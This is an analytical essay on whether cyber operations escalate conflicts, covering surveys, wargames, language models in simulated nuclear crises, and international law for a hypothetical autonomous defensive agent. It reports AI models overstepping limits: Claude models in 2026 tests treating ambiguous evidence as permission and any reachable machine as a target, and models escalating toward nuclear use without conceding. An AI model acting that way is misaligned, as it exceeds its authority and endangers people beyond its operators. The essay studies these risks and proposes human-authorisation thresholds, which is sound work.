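Selection is a bigger problem than sample size. Governments decide which operations to carry out, and in the United States the 2012 directive required any operation likely to have serious consequences to go to the president. If officials turned down the riskiest proposals, the dataset shows only how victims reacted to the rest. An agent acting without orders would sometimes carry out operations that a reviewer would have stopped, and the data contain little about how victims would react to those.

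The dataset also depends on public attribution, so it omits operations that both governments kept quiet. Researchers have no settled way to measure escalation either. According to the abstract of *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026), they often use incident counts or severity as a stand-in for it, and rarely follow rules that others could reproduce.

### What the public would support

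Public opinion can push leaders towards retaliation or hold them back. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the way an attacker does the damage affects public support for retaliation. Americans read one of nine accounts of an attack on a US power plant, which varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effects, such as economic harm or deaths (Schneider 2018). In results published in 2019, people were much less willing to retaliate with force against a cyber attack than against a conventional attack that did the same damage. Kreps and Schneider called this gap a firebreak, meaning that it makes a cyber conflict less likely to escalate to conventional force.

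The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes survey research by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, who found that support for harsher retaliation rises gradually as people judge an attack to be more severe, with no clear line between minor and serious attacks. *Responding to uncertainty* reports a survey experiment in which an attack's covertness, meaning how certain the victim is of the culprit and when it finds out, affected support for retaliation more than the weapon or the damage did. Sukin, a political scientist at Oxford, found that Americans choosing among possible strikes cared most about expected casualties, but favoured cyber attacks over every other kind of weapon even when other features were the same.

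Jensen and Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) reports the results of a survey experiment on how people respond to an international crisis. YouGov surveyed about a thousand adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel and collected 2,993 usable responses. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals, Green and Purple, in a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had triggered the crisis and whether respondents could choose cyber responses.

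| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Share escalating, lowest and highest of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% | 8.4%–11.0% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 14.0%–16.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% | 4.8%–6.0% |

Nationality affected people's choices much more than the cyber elements did. Within each country, the share choosing to escalate varied by less than three percentage points across the versions. Jensen and Valeriano emphasise that Russians chose to de-escalate more often when they had cyber options (53.4% against 48.6%, with about 500 people in each group), but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

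There is better evidence that people substitute cyber operations for military gestures. Among Americans, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they had them. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an earlier online survey of 800 people, which Jensen and Valeriano's team combined with crisis games. In the survey, 52% preferred to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic steps and 18% chose escalatory ones.

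Each of these surveys records a single decision by people with no responsibility for the result. Because no opponent responds, the surveys can show whether people would take a first escalatory step, but not whether two governments would keep escalating.

### Wargames with officials and experts

Wargames put people in groups and under some pressure. *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2022) reviews Schneider's findings from six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched offensive cyber operations only after they had attacked with conventional weapons. They said they held back because cyber attacks seemed highly escalatory and might even lead to nuclear war.

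*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) later tested this fear in a simulated nuclear crisis. In a series of three-hour games, 580 players formed 115 teams at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

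The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a time, and told others that the enemy had such a weapon against them. The remaining teams had both conditions or neither.

| | Both sides have the weapon | Only the team has it | Only the enemy has it | Neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
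| Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | 92% | 82% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

None of the teams that were only vulnerable to the enemy's weapon used their nuclear forces, though they should have been the quickest to do so if vulnerability makes states panic. About 60% of their players in the first scenario, and 48% in the second, thought the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Some doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. This is evidence against the most extreme version of Acton's argument, in which a state fires its nuclear weapons before a hacker can disable them.

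The danger came from the teams that had the cyber weapon, which they trusted even though its description contained the same warnings about uncertainty as the description of their own weakness. Of the 43 teams that set out to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 39 included a cyber attack on its command systems. About 30% of the teams that had no such weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players described it as a less escalatory option, partly because it was covert. These players thought cyber attacks fairly safe and used them against the most dangerous target available, unlike the officials in the earlier games, who had feared them and used them sparingly.

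To keep their deterrent working, several vulnerable teams also gave junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons or automated the launch. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate even if only the command system had been successfully attacked. An intrusion could therefore lead a government to remove the people who might later prevent an accident, even if it did not frighten the government into launching.

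The game has clear limits. Roughly ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the differences between groups rest on small numbers. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon far more effective than a real one would probably be. Players learned of their vulnerability from a briefing, which is probably less alarming than finding a foreign program in their own systems during a crisis. The opponent never moved, so the game can show players' first moves but not whether the two sides would keep escalating in response to each other.

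### Why states have held back

Borghard and Lonergan attribute the restraint to the nature of cyber weapons. Serious attacks take long preparation, so a state that wants to retaliate may not have access to a suitable target in time. By one estimate they cite, gathering intelligence for an operation may take a hundred times as much time and money as carrying it out. A state also loses access when the victim fixes the flaw that provided it. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months. These delays give leaders time to calm down and reconsider.

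The damage from cyber operations is also limited compared with that of bombs. Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012, some of them for weeks, and about 50 people died because of the outages. Borghard and Lonergan reason that a cyber attack causing a similar blackout might kill a similar number, far fewer than a small conventional campaign could kill. Victims therefore have less reason to answer with force.

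A cyberattack usually also reveals the intruder's tools and closes off a source of intelligence, so a government may prefer to keep watching. Borghard and Lonergan accept that a state might set these concerns aside if the stakes were high enough. It might then find that it had no effective cyber option and use conventional force instead, which they consider the main danger.

Erica Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan have since added a more political explanation. In a crisis, a government may use a cyber operation for "accommodative signalling", acting firmly enough to satisfy its public and allies while showing the rival that it does not want a war. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* applies the idea to the Biden administration, which bombed targets in Iraq and Syria and reportedly conducted cyber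 operations as well. *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a chapter of the Lonergans' book, tests their wider theory on incidents between rival states.

This works only if the rival can understand the signal, and Schneider found no evidence from wargames that cyber operations are effective signals. The rival may not connect the damage with the sender, and a hidden act that demands little of the sender is weak proof of resolve. However, a government can calm its own public even if its rival misses the message.

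A related theory is that cyber operations act as a pressure valve, letting states respond to a provocation without violence. In June 2019, after Iran had shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond violently. The case fits the theory well, although Iran may have had other reasons for avoiding a war.

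### Calm periods and crises

Healey and Jervis accept most of this evidence but doubt that it will hold in all conditions. Major powers have been relatively peaceful since the end of the Cold War, so cyber operations may look stabilising because the governments that used them did not want to fight. If one of those governments thought war was likely, the same operations could make matters worse.

Cyber conflict could become serious enough to cause a crisis by itself. An American cyber defence unit of about 25 people in 1998 had grown into a command with at least 6,200 operational staff by 2018, and rivals had built commands of their own. A crisis with some other cause could also tempt states into riskier operations than they would accept in quiet times.

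Healey and Jervis call the last and most worrying possibility the "escalation inversion". Cyber weapons work best by surprise and may stop working at any moment, so a government that expects war has a reason to use them early. Its rival knows this and has the same reason. They compare the pressure to the mobilisation timetables of 1914, which made it dangerous for any country to wait. Even the belief that cyber attacks are safe could add to the danger. If Americans would not take a surprise cyber attack very seriously, as Kreps and Schneider's survey suggests, an adversary may think it can risk one.

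The strategist Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyber attack would achieve much. The attacker would occupy no territory, and Freedman expects that the victim would respond, perhaps with its armed forces, even while it was still restoring power and computer systems. That is a good reason for a careful government not to start a war this way. But the incentive to strike early depends on what leaders believe, and the teams in the nuclear game trusted their cyber weapon on little evidence.

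The argument is untested in the case that matters most, because there has been no military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals in which both used cyber operations. Fischerkeller, who helped develop persistent engagement, concludes from this that policymakers should not expect cyber operations to calm a crisis. He restricts the idea of agreed competition to conditions short of military crisis, and warns that even reversible operations may not reassure a rival under pressure. Healey agrees with him on this point, which is significant because the two disagree about peacetime.

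In the American campaign against Iran in February 2026, Cyber Command acted before the bombers. This fits the prediction that states use cyber operations early once war is near, but it is much weaker evidence on whether such operations cause wars, because Washington had already decided to attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments put language models in the role of governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play eight invented nations over fourteen turns, with a cyber attack as one of the starting scenarios. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

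Newer models are more capable players but have not become reliably cautious. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models chose from a scale of actions that included nuclear signalling, the use of tactical nuclear weapons and all-out nuclear war. Every model made nuclear threats, but they differed sharply in their willingness to go further. Losing models never made even a symbolic concession. The paper suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give way, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

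The simulation also included random accidents that could escalate a crisis beyond the level a player chose. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), and in another it chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725). Accidents raised both to 1,000. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

Leaders who ask for advice in a crisis could get very different recommendations from different models, and a model that never proposes a concession would leave out an option that has ended many real crises. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran wargames with both human experts and models and found differences between them, though human experts are an imperfect comparison.

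The experiments are much less informative about an agent defending a network. In them, models acted explicitly for a state and chose openly among threats, attacks and negotiations. A defensive agent might have to decide whether to follow a connection or try a password, and might never take into account that a foreign government would see the choice as hostile. A model that was very cautious about nuclear weapons could still log in to the wrong server. The AI companies' tests in 2026, in which models entered real systems while pursuing ordinary technical goals, are better evidence about that mistake. The random accidents in the simulations come closest to it, because their outcomes went beyond what anyone had chosen.

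### Whether restraint would survive autonomous operation

Automation most clearly weakens the argument that cyber weapons are slow to prepare. Agents can already turn many published flaws into working exploits for a few dollars each. A state that lost its access to a target might regain it within hours, and its leaders would have less time to reconsider. The change would be smaller for isolated networks and specialised industrial equipment, which still require physical access or long study to attack. These are the best-protected targets and the ones whose loss would hurt a state most.

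The limited damage of cyber operations should carry over better to autonomous agents, since wiping a server does no more harm when software decides to do it. A government that has lost some data will still have little reason to respond with air strikes. This is probably the best argument against expecting a stray agent to start a war, but it depends on the agent avoiding systems that lives or nuclear forces depend on, and an agent cannot always tell which those are. Fischerkeller cites three reasons why even careful planners misjudge effects: target systems are complex, damage can spread through connected networks, and a local failure can cascade, for example from a small power grid to a larger one.

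Uncertainty about effects restrains people because they worry about it, as the officials in the Naval War College games did. An agent would hold back only if its designers had made it stop when unsure, and several of the Claude models in the 2026 incidents instead treated ambiguous evidence as permission to continue. The trade-off between attacking and spying likewise restrains only those who are aware of it. A commander knows, or can ask, whether an ally is collecting intelligence from a server, but an agent may not know that there is anything to lose. If new access is easy to gain, the agent's operators also have less reason to protect the access they already have.

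Signalling depends even more on human choice. A government that substitutes a cyber operation for an air strike is showing restraint, and its rival can sometimes recognise this. An intrusion by an agent acting without orders reflects no such choice, which is also a problem for tacit bargaining. If unplanned intrusions became common, leaders could still choose a cyber operation as a mild response, but rivals would find it harder to recognise as a deliberate signal.

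Cyber operations would still work as a pressure valve, but only for the country that the agent enters. President Trump's decision in 2019 relieved pressure because the public and the armed forces already expected a response. An agent that intrudes during a quiet week relieves no pressure and may create some in the country it enters. That country's leaders could then relieve that pressure by answering with a cyber operation instead of force. This would probably keep most incidents small, provided that people decide on the reply.

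It is unclear how the public would react to an intrusion by an autonomous agent, because none of these surveys covered one. People might forgive a software error more readily than a deliberate attack, or they might be angrier that a foreign state had released a program it could not control. The covertness experiment suggests that their reaction would depend largely on how soon, and with how much certainty, they learned who was responsible.

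The number of operations may matter more than any of these factors. If a dangerous crisis lasts two weeks in a given year and intrusions occur at random, a state whose operators make 20 defensive intrusions a year has a 46% chance of making none during the crisis. A state whose agents make 2,000 should expect to make about 77. States may have shown restraint in the past partly because few intrusions happened during crises, and agents running all year would be active in every crisis. Operators could switch the agents off when tension rose, but that is also when they would most want to know what the other side was doing.

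## What international law asks of an agent that crosses a border

A government that finds a foreign agent in its networks has to decide whether the intrusion was illegal, partly because the answer affects what it may lawfully do in response. Haataja examines the question through a hypothetical program called Chaos, which state A uses to protect its government systems and critical infrastructure. Chaos normally blocks hostile traffic. If that fails, it can trace an attack to its source and disrupt the computers behind it, without human direction at the time. In this scenario, state B attacks, blocking fails, and Chaos acts against computers in B.

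Chaos might only trace the source, or it might then disrupt a server or cause physical damage. It might also find B's malware dormant in A's power grid and act before the malware activates. Whether Chaos's action is lawful depends mainly on its effects in B and on what B did first.

### Responsibility and the three prohibitions

Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers generally accept as a reliable statement of customary law, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is simple if A's armed forces run Chaos. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) explains that a military unit's use of an autonomous program is its state's act whether or not the unit foresaw the consequences.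 The Commission's articles also make a state responsible for officials who exceed their instructions, so A could hardly deny responsibility for Chaos because it strayed from its orders.

A company's conduct counts as the state's only in certain circumstances, for instance if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a hospital's security product deleted files on a foreign server, the hospital's government would not normally be responsible. The United States probably would be responsible if a company did the same under the American programme of August 2026, in which companies operate against foreign criminals with official approval and direction.

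Chaos could break the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force. A state's sovereignty is its supreme authority within its own territory. According to Schmitt, a cyber operation can violate it by causing enough harm there, or by interfering with or taking over a function that only governments perform, such as collecting taxes or running elections. The rule against intervention prohibits one state from coercing another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and most states judge whether a cyber operation qualifies as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional weapons.

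None of these rules depends on whether A calls the operation defensive. American military doctrine classifies missions by the commander's intent, but that intent does not change the damage to a server in B. A defensive purpose becomes relevant if A has to justify an otherwise unlawful act by pleading self-defence, countermeasures or necessity, each of which has its own conditions.

### Chaos only traces the source

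In the mildest version, Chaos enters a server in B, copies its connection logs and leaves. This is espionage, which international law barely regulates in peacetime. Most lawyers infer that spying is lawful unless it breaks a specific rule, such as one protecting diplomats. Haataja concludes that few states would object on legal grounds to Chaos's actions. Chaos has used no force and coerced nobody, so A does not need to invoke self-defence.

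The only serious dispute is about sovereignty. France and Iran have taken positions that suggest any unauthorised penetration of their systems violates it, and the scholar François Delerue takes a similar view. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) treats sovereignty as a rule that cyber operations can break, but does not accept that every unauthorised intrusion breaks it. Britain denies that there is a separate rule. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that sovereignty was a general principle from which nobody could yet derive a specific prohibition for cyberspace.

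The British view had support in Washington. Corn and Taylor (2017), in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, made a similar case in a personal capacity. Corn was then Cyber Command's senior lawyer, and Taylor had been a senior lawyer at the Pentagon. They observed that most cyber operations fall short of force and do not fit neatly within the rule against intervention either. So if there is no separate rule of sovereignty, much of what states do to each other's networks is lawful. A 2017 Pentagon memorandum took this position, but the United States has since moved away from it.

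The table applies these readings to three things Chaos might do on the same server.

| Government's reading | Copies the logs | Briefly disables the server | Destroys equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Iran | Probably a breach of sovereignty | Breach of sovereignty | Breach of sovereignty; also of the ban on force if serious |
| New Zealand | No breach | No breach if the step is necessary for defence and does minimal damage | Breach of sovereignty if the harm is significant; also of the ban on force if serious |
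| United Kingdom | No breach | Breach only if it is coercive intervention | Breach only if it is intervention or a use of force |

Suppose a trace runs through hijacked routers in Lyon, Auckland and Leeds, and Chaos gives each router the same command. France may see a violation of international law where New Zealand and Britain see none. No government's position binds the others, because customary law develops from what states generally do and accept as law. Until most states agree, each judges an intrusion by its own reading of the law.

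This disagreement could aggravate a conflict. If a British agent copied logs from a French server, France could consider itself the injured party and respond with a countermeasure, such as suspending a treaty obligation it owes to Britain. Britain would see no earlier wrong to justify the suspension, and might consider France the first to break the law. Close allies would presumably settle this informally, but rivals might not.

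Even a harmless trace may be unlawful if its purpose is law enforcement. Schmitt gives the example of a police program that enters criminals' computers abroad to gather evidence. Without the host state's consent, this usurps a governmental function and is a violation even if it causes no damage. An agent would therefore need to know why its owner wanted the trace. The same trace might be lawful espionage if its purpose were to warn potential victims, but might be unlawful if its purpose were to build a prosecution.

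Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published new positions on cyber law in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. The changes in New Zealand's updated statement concerned collective countermeasures, states' duties over activity on their territory, and the law of armed conflict, so its view of sovereignty dates from 2020. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the European Union counted more than 100 states that had published positions alone or jointly. At the same meeting, China added "digital sovereignty" to its older principle of cyber sovereignty, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026).

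Further statements have not produced agreement on where a violation begins. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) still describes rival camps, with Russia and China favouring strict national control. A government that takes this view of its networks is unlikely to accept that a foreign military agent was only observing.

### Chaos disrupts a server

Suppose Chaos goes further and stops the server that B's hackers are using. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view is that an operation violates sovereignty if it permanently disables equipment or damages it enough that the owner must repair or replace it. The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives. States have not agreed on whether stopping a server violates sovereignty if the server works again after a restart.

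New Zealand's position is unusually helpful to A. It permits necessary measures "with minimally destructive effects" against malicious activity, even if they affect another country. New Zealand would judge each case by the scale of the effects, the objective of the operation and the nature of the target. An operation's purpose can therefore make some difference to whether it is a breach, though a defensive motive would not excuse significant harm.

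A's disruption would rarely count as intervention, because B's cross-border attack on A is already subject to international law and so is not a matter B may decide freely. A brief outage would not normally be a use of force either, so A would not need to invoke self-defence to justify it.

Chaos would have to establish which country the server was in, whether the outage would be temporary, and what else the server did. The last is the hardest to establish. If the server also processed tax returns, stopping it could interfere with a governmental function, which violates sovereignty even without lasting damage.

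### Chaos causes physical damage

Suppose the server also controls the cooling at a chemical plant, and a tank ruptures when Chaos shuts the server down. Significant physical damage would violate B's sovereignty and probably also the ban on the use of force.

A would be responsible even if nobody in A had expected the rupture. The International Law Commission holds that intention matters only if the rule requires it, and neither sovereignty nor the ban on force does. A state can therefore violate both by accident. Stuxnet spread by mistake to computers in countries other than Iran, where it did no damage. Haataja argues that if it had done serious damage there, its makers would have used force against those countries too.

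Intervention differs from a violation of sovereignty because it requires coercion, which implies an aim. If Chaos accidentally disabled the computers counting votes in B's election, A would have violated B's sovereignty, but it would not have intervened unless it had meant to take away B's choice in the election. This distinction may not help A much in practice. New Zealand accepts that a victim can sometimes infer coercive intent from the effects, and a government whose election has just collapsed may be quick to do so.

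A could still justify the damage as self-defence, which permits necessary and proportionate force against an armed attack. Most states count only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, while the United States counts any unlawful use of force. An attack that kills many people clearly qualifies. France would also include attacks that cause considerable economic damage, but most governments have not said whether they agree.

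To use this justification lawfully, Chaos would need to make several judgements correctly:

- whether B was responsible for the attack, in law as well as in fact;
- whether the attack was serious enough to be an armed attack;
- whether blocking the traffic, diplomacy or anything else short of force could end it;
- how much force would end it, and no more.

The conditions for using force in self-defence would rarely hold. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Stroppa notes that no state or international organisation had yet classed a cyber operation as an armed attack. A program authorised to use force in self-defence would be making a decision that governments had avoided, even after Stuxnet.

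It is unclear whether an honest mistake would excuse A. Most rules have no general exception for mistakes of fact. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study edited by Schmitt, says that a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence would excuse the use of force. The International Court of Justice seemed to take the opposite view in 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. A mistake about the law, such as where the threshold for an armed attack lies, is no excuse.

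### Chaos acts against dormant malware

In the fourth version, tension is rising and Chaos finds malware in A's infrastructure that would let B shut down power grids or open the floodgates of dams. The situation resembles Volt Typhoon, except that the victim's own software has to decide what to do. B has damaged nothing yet, so A could justify force only as anticipatory self-defence.

Many states accept some right to strike first against an imminent attack. Under the classic test, from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. In 2017 Australia's attorney general, George Brandis, argued that a state may act if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. Most states reject force against threats that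 are not yet imminent.

Chaos would have to judge whether B intended to use the malware, how soon and with what effect, and those judgements would depend on diplomacy and military movements as much as on code. A could also delete the malware. As long as that would work, force in B would be unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Chaos could justify force only if it had good reason to think that B was about to attack by another route that A could not close.

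If Chaos only disrupted a server in B, the disruption might still violate B's sovereignty, but not the ban on the use of force. It would not be intervention if A's only aim was to prevent an attack. A would not need to claim self-defence for so small an act, but it might need another justification, which could depend on whether B broke the law by planting the malware. B probably did on the French reading, but on the British reading A would have to show that B's access was already coercive.

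Haataja notes that, under NATO's cyber doctrine, even information gathering could trigger self-defence if it enables an imminent conventional attack. If Chaos mapped B's air-defence network during a crisis to follow a hacker, B could claim self-defence against A on the same grounds.

### Countermeasures

If B's attack was unlawful but not an armed attack, A may be able to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make the responsible state stop or pay reparations. Countermeasures may target computers unconnected with the original attack and need not be cyber operations. They cannot be meant as punishment, and the International Law Commission and most states hold that they must not involve force.

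The first condition, that a wrongful act has already occurred, would exclude much of what Chaos would otherwise pursue. Most recorded cyber operations between rival states are espionage, and if peacetime espionage is lawful, its victim has no right to take countermeasures, however much it has lost. A narrow reading of sovereignty therefore gives a state's agents more freedom abroad but fewer grounds for responding to other states' agents.

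The table sets out the main conditions and how far software could check them.

| Condition | What software could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier wrongful act | What the intruder copied, changed or disabled | Whether this broke a rule whose scope states dispute |
| Attribution to a state | The machines and tools involved | Whether a government directed the people using them |
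| A call to stop, notice and an offer to negotiate | Whether somebody has sent the messages | Whether the case is urgent enough to omit notice |
| Proportionality | The damage on A's side and some of the damage in B | Whether that damage suits the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake |
| Reversibility as far as possible | Whether Chaos can restore a setting or file | Whether a customer or hospital has suffered irreversible harm |
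| Ending the measure once B complies | Whether the hostile traffic has stopped | Whether B has complied or its hackers have changed servers |

The duty to give notice is the most obvious problem for an automatic response. The International Law Commission requires the injured state to call on the other to stop, to announce its countermeasures and to offer to negotiate, but allows "urgent" measures without advance notice. France, the Netherlands and the United States have argued against giving notice if it would spoil the measure, and Britain has objected that notice could reveal sensitive capabilities. Schmitt concludes that an automatic response could be lawful if A had a convincing reason for speed. Stroppa is stricter, holding that A must normally call on B to stop even in an urgent case, and must assess urgency each time. A permanent setting that omitted notice would fall short of that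 standard.

If state A responded to an attack by acting against state B, and B turned out not to be behind it, A would usually be responsible for the error. According to the International Law Commission and most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts, A would itself have broken the law. A minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Schmitt supports the majority because the innocent state would otherwise have to bear its losses without compensation.

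Stroppa concludes that autonomous software cannot make such judgements because nobody can encode qualitative assessments in a program. That objection applies more to rule-based systems than to today's language models, which can read a diplomatic cable and write a plausible argument about proportionality. But that argument may be wrong, and a model that treated ambiguous evidence as the Claude models did in the 2026 incidents could produce a legal justification for almost any countermeasure. The model would also often lack the secret intelligence that attribution requires.

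Stroppa sees more room for retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as blocking another state's traffic or watching its hackers through decoys on one's own network. Retorsion does not require attribution, a prior wrong or proportionality. Stroppa suggests that an agent could gain access to an adversary's network and leave its own government to decide whether to use that access. This would be retorsion only if the break-in itself were lawful, which depends on how the disagreement over sovereignty is resolved.

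### Necessity

Necessity justifies an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril". The acting state does not have to show that any state was behind the threat, and the threat need not be unlawful. This makes necessity the most promising justification for an agent that cannot identify an intruder. Japan's government expects to rely on it for some of its operations on foreign servers.

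A state can plead necessity only if the danger is real, not merely possible, and it has no lawful alternative. The response must not seriously impair another state's essential interests. A state that has contributed to the danger cannot invoke necessity, and a critic might argue that a government had contributed by leaving a well-known flaw in its power grid unpatched. It is unsettled whether necessity can ever justify force.

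Software could help show that a power grid was about to fail, but it would be much less able to show that blocking traffic or contacting the server's owner or the other government would not work. France treats a plea of necessity as a political decision to be made case by case, so even an accurate program might lack the authority to make it. Defenders could settle some questions in advance, such as which systems' loss would threaten the country, but not whether an alternative will be available when an attack happens.

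### A hijacked router in a neutral state

The hardest case involves a third state, C, that has no part in the dispute. Suppose B's hackers attack A's hospitals through a family's router in C, and neither the family nor C's government knows. Chaos finds the router and can either delete the hackers' software or disable the router.

A countermeasure justifies state A's conduct only towards B, the state that committed the wrong. However strong A's case against B, a third state, C, keeps its own complaint. Schmitt discusses a countermeasure against B that spills over into C and permanently disables equipment there. A has violated C's sovereignty, in Schmitt's view even if it reasonably believed that no spill-over would occur.

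A could argue that C had failed to stop its territory from being used against others. States disagree about whether international law imposes such a duty in cyberspace. New Zealand is not yet convinced that it does. It would limit any duty to taking reasonable steps, within the government's capacity, when the government actually knows of the activity. C probably won't know of the activity until somebody tells it. If Chaos acts within seconds of finding the router, C will have had no chance to respond.

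Self-defence would require an armed attack, and even then its use on C's territory would be controversial. Some governments accept force against hackers or terrorists who are not acting for any state if the host country is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. A government that nobody has contacted has not shown that it is unwilling. France accepts self-defence only if a state is directly or indirectly responsible for the attack.

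Necessity is A's best justification, because it can apply to an innocent state. The case is strong if disabling one household's router is the only way to save patients who would otherwise die within minutes. But the same botnet might contain thousands of routers in C, including some that serve clinics, and disabling them all could endanger C's own essential interests. In most intrusions A also has an alternative, because it can block the router's address at its own perimeter.

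Deleting the malware and leaving the router working is the easiest action to defend. New Zealand would probably find no violation, but France's position suggests that France would find one, even though the household would benefit. C's consent would resolve the matter, but it takes time to get. An agent moving back along a relay network might pass through five countries before any of them answered a request for consent, and it would need a separate justification in each country that objected. It might also be unable to tell which countries it had entered, because internet addresses are an imperfect guide to location.

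A household losing its internet connection would rarely cause a crisis between A and C. The danger is greater if C is also a rival of A's, or if the hijacked machine belongs to C's army. C would then have a legal complaint against A and little reason to believe that the agent was pursuing somebody else.

### Whether autonomy raises a new legal question

Schmitt argues that autonomy essentially does not change the legal analysis. States program autonomous software and decide to use it, so its conduct is theirs. The legal tests concern effects, and the damage to a server is the same whether a person or a program chose the command. Unpredictable software makes the rules harder to apply with confidence, but Schmitt calls these "dilemmas of fact, not law". Haataja also finds nothing new in the core issues. The practical risk is greater for defensive agents than for weapons such as Stuxnet, because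 a weapon's makers usually know its target beforehand, while a defensive agent has to assess whatever it encounters.

This view is convincing for the basic prohibitions. It also has the useful consequence that a state cannot escape responsibility by giving up control. Schmitt argues that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reason it has to bear the consequences of mistakes.

The view is less convincing where the law refers to somebody's state of mind. If a reasonable mistake can excuse self-defence, a court would have to decide whose belief to examine when software chose to act. It might examine whether the commander, when switching Chaos on perhaps months earlier, believed it was reliable. That is a different question from whether the evidence on the night of the attack justified a response, and no existing case seems to answer it.

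Intervention raises a similar problem. Suppose Chaos, without instructions, locked a ministry's files to make B tighten its licensing rules for hosting companies. A person who did this for A would be coercing B over its domestic law. Haataja looks to the intention of the state that uses the program, and nobody in A intended to coerce B. A might therefore escape the charge of intervention, although it would still have interfered with a governmental function and so violated B's sovereignty. Britain recognises no separate rule of sovereignty, so if B shared that view, it would have no clear legal complaint about the blackmail.

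## Limits that could keep an agent within its authority

Keeping an agent within its authority depends mostly on how its owners authorise and build it. Agreements between governments could limit the harm when those precautions fail, and international law determines who is responsible after an agent has exceeded its authority.

### Authority by action and place

American doctrine classifies missions by the commander's intent. An agent given only a purpose must work out which actions serve it, and several Claude models in the 2026 tests concluded that any machine they could reach was a legitimate target. A commander could instead authorise particular actions on particular machines and forbid everything else. Software can use an inventory to check whether an action falls within the order "isolate any computer on our network", but it has no similar way to check an action against "stop this intrusion".

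Such orders weaken the first premise of the escalation argument, that agents will enter foreign systems, but only for entries that nobody ordered. They also make the agent less flexible, because it will stop in unforeseen situations, including some where continuing would do no harm. Forbidding only the places known to be dangerous would often fail, because internet addresses are a poor guide to who owns a machine. A list of permitted machines is safer, but it can go out of date. If a ministry gives up a rented cloud server, the provider may assign its address to a business the next day, and the agent may treat that business's website as the ministry's.

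*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, proposes four principles for agents that defend power grids and similar systems: limits on autonomy, thresholds for calling in a person, records that outsiders can audit, and coordination across borders. The limits form an "autonomy envelope". It lists the actions the agent may take, such as isolating part of a network, and the equipment it may never alter by itself, such as the relays that cut the current when a fault occurs. It also sets time limits that a person must renew and a safe state for the agent to fall back to if its sensors fail.

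The agent must ask for authorisation, or drop to a more restricted mode, if

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX.

Here t is how long the agent has been acting alone, T is the time limit, and each τ is a threshold that the operators set. Externality means the effect on anyone outside the operator's own systems. Suppose an agent is 97% confident that it has found an attack, above a threshold of 90%, but its response would cut off a neighbouring utility. The last condition alone would send the decision to a person.

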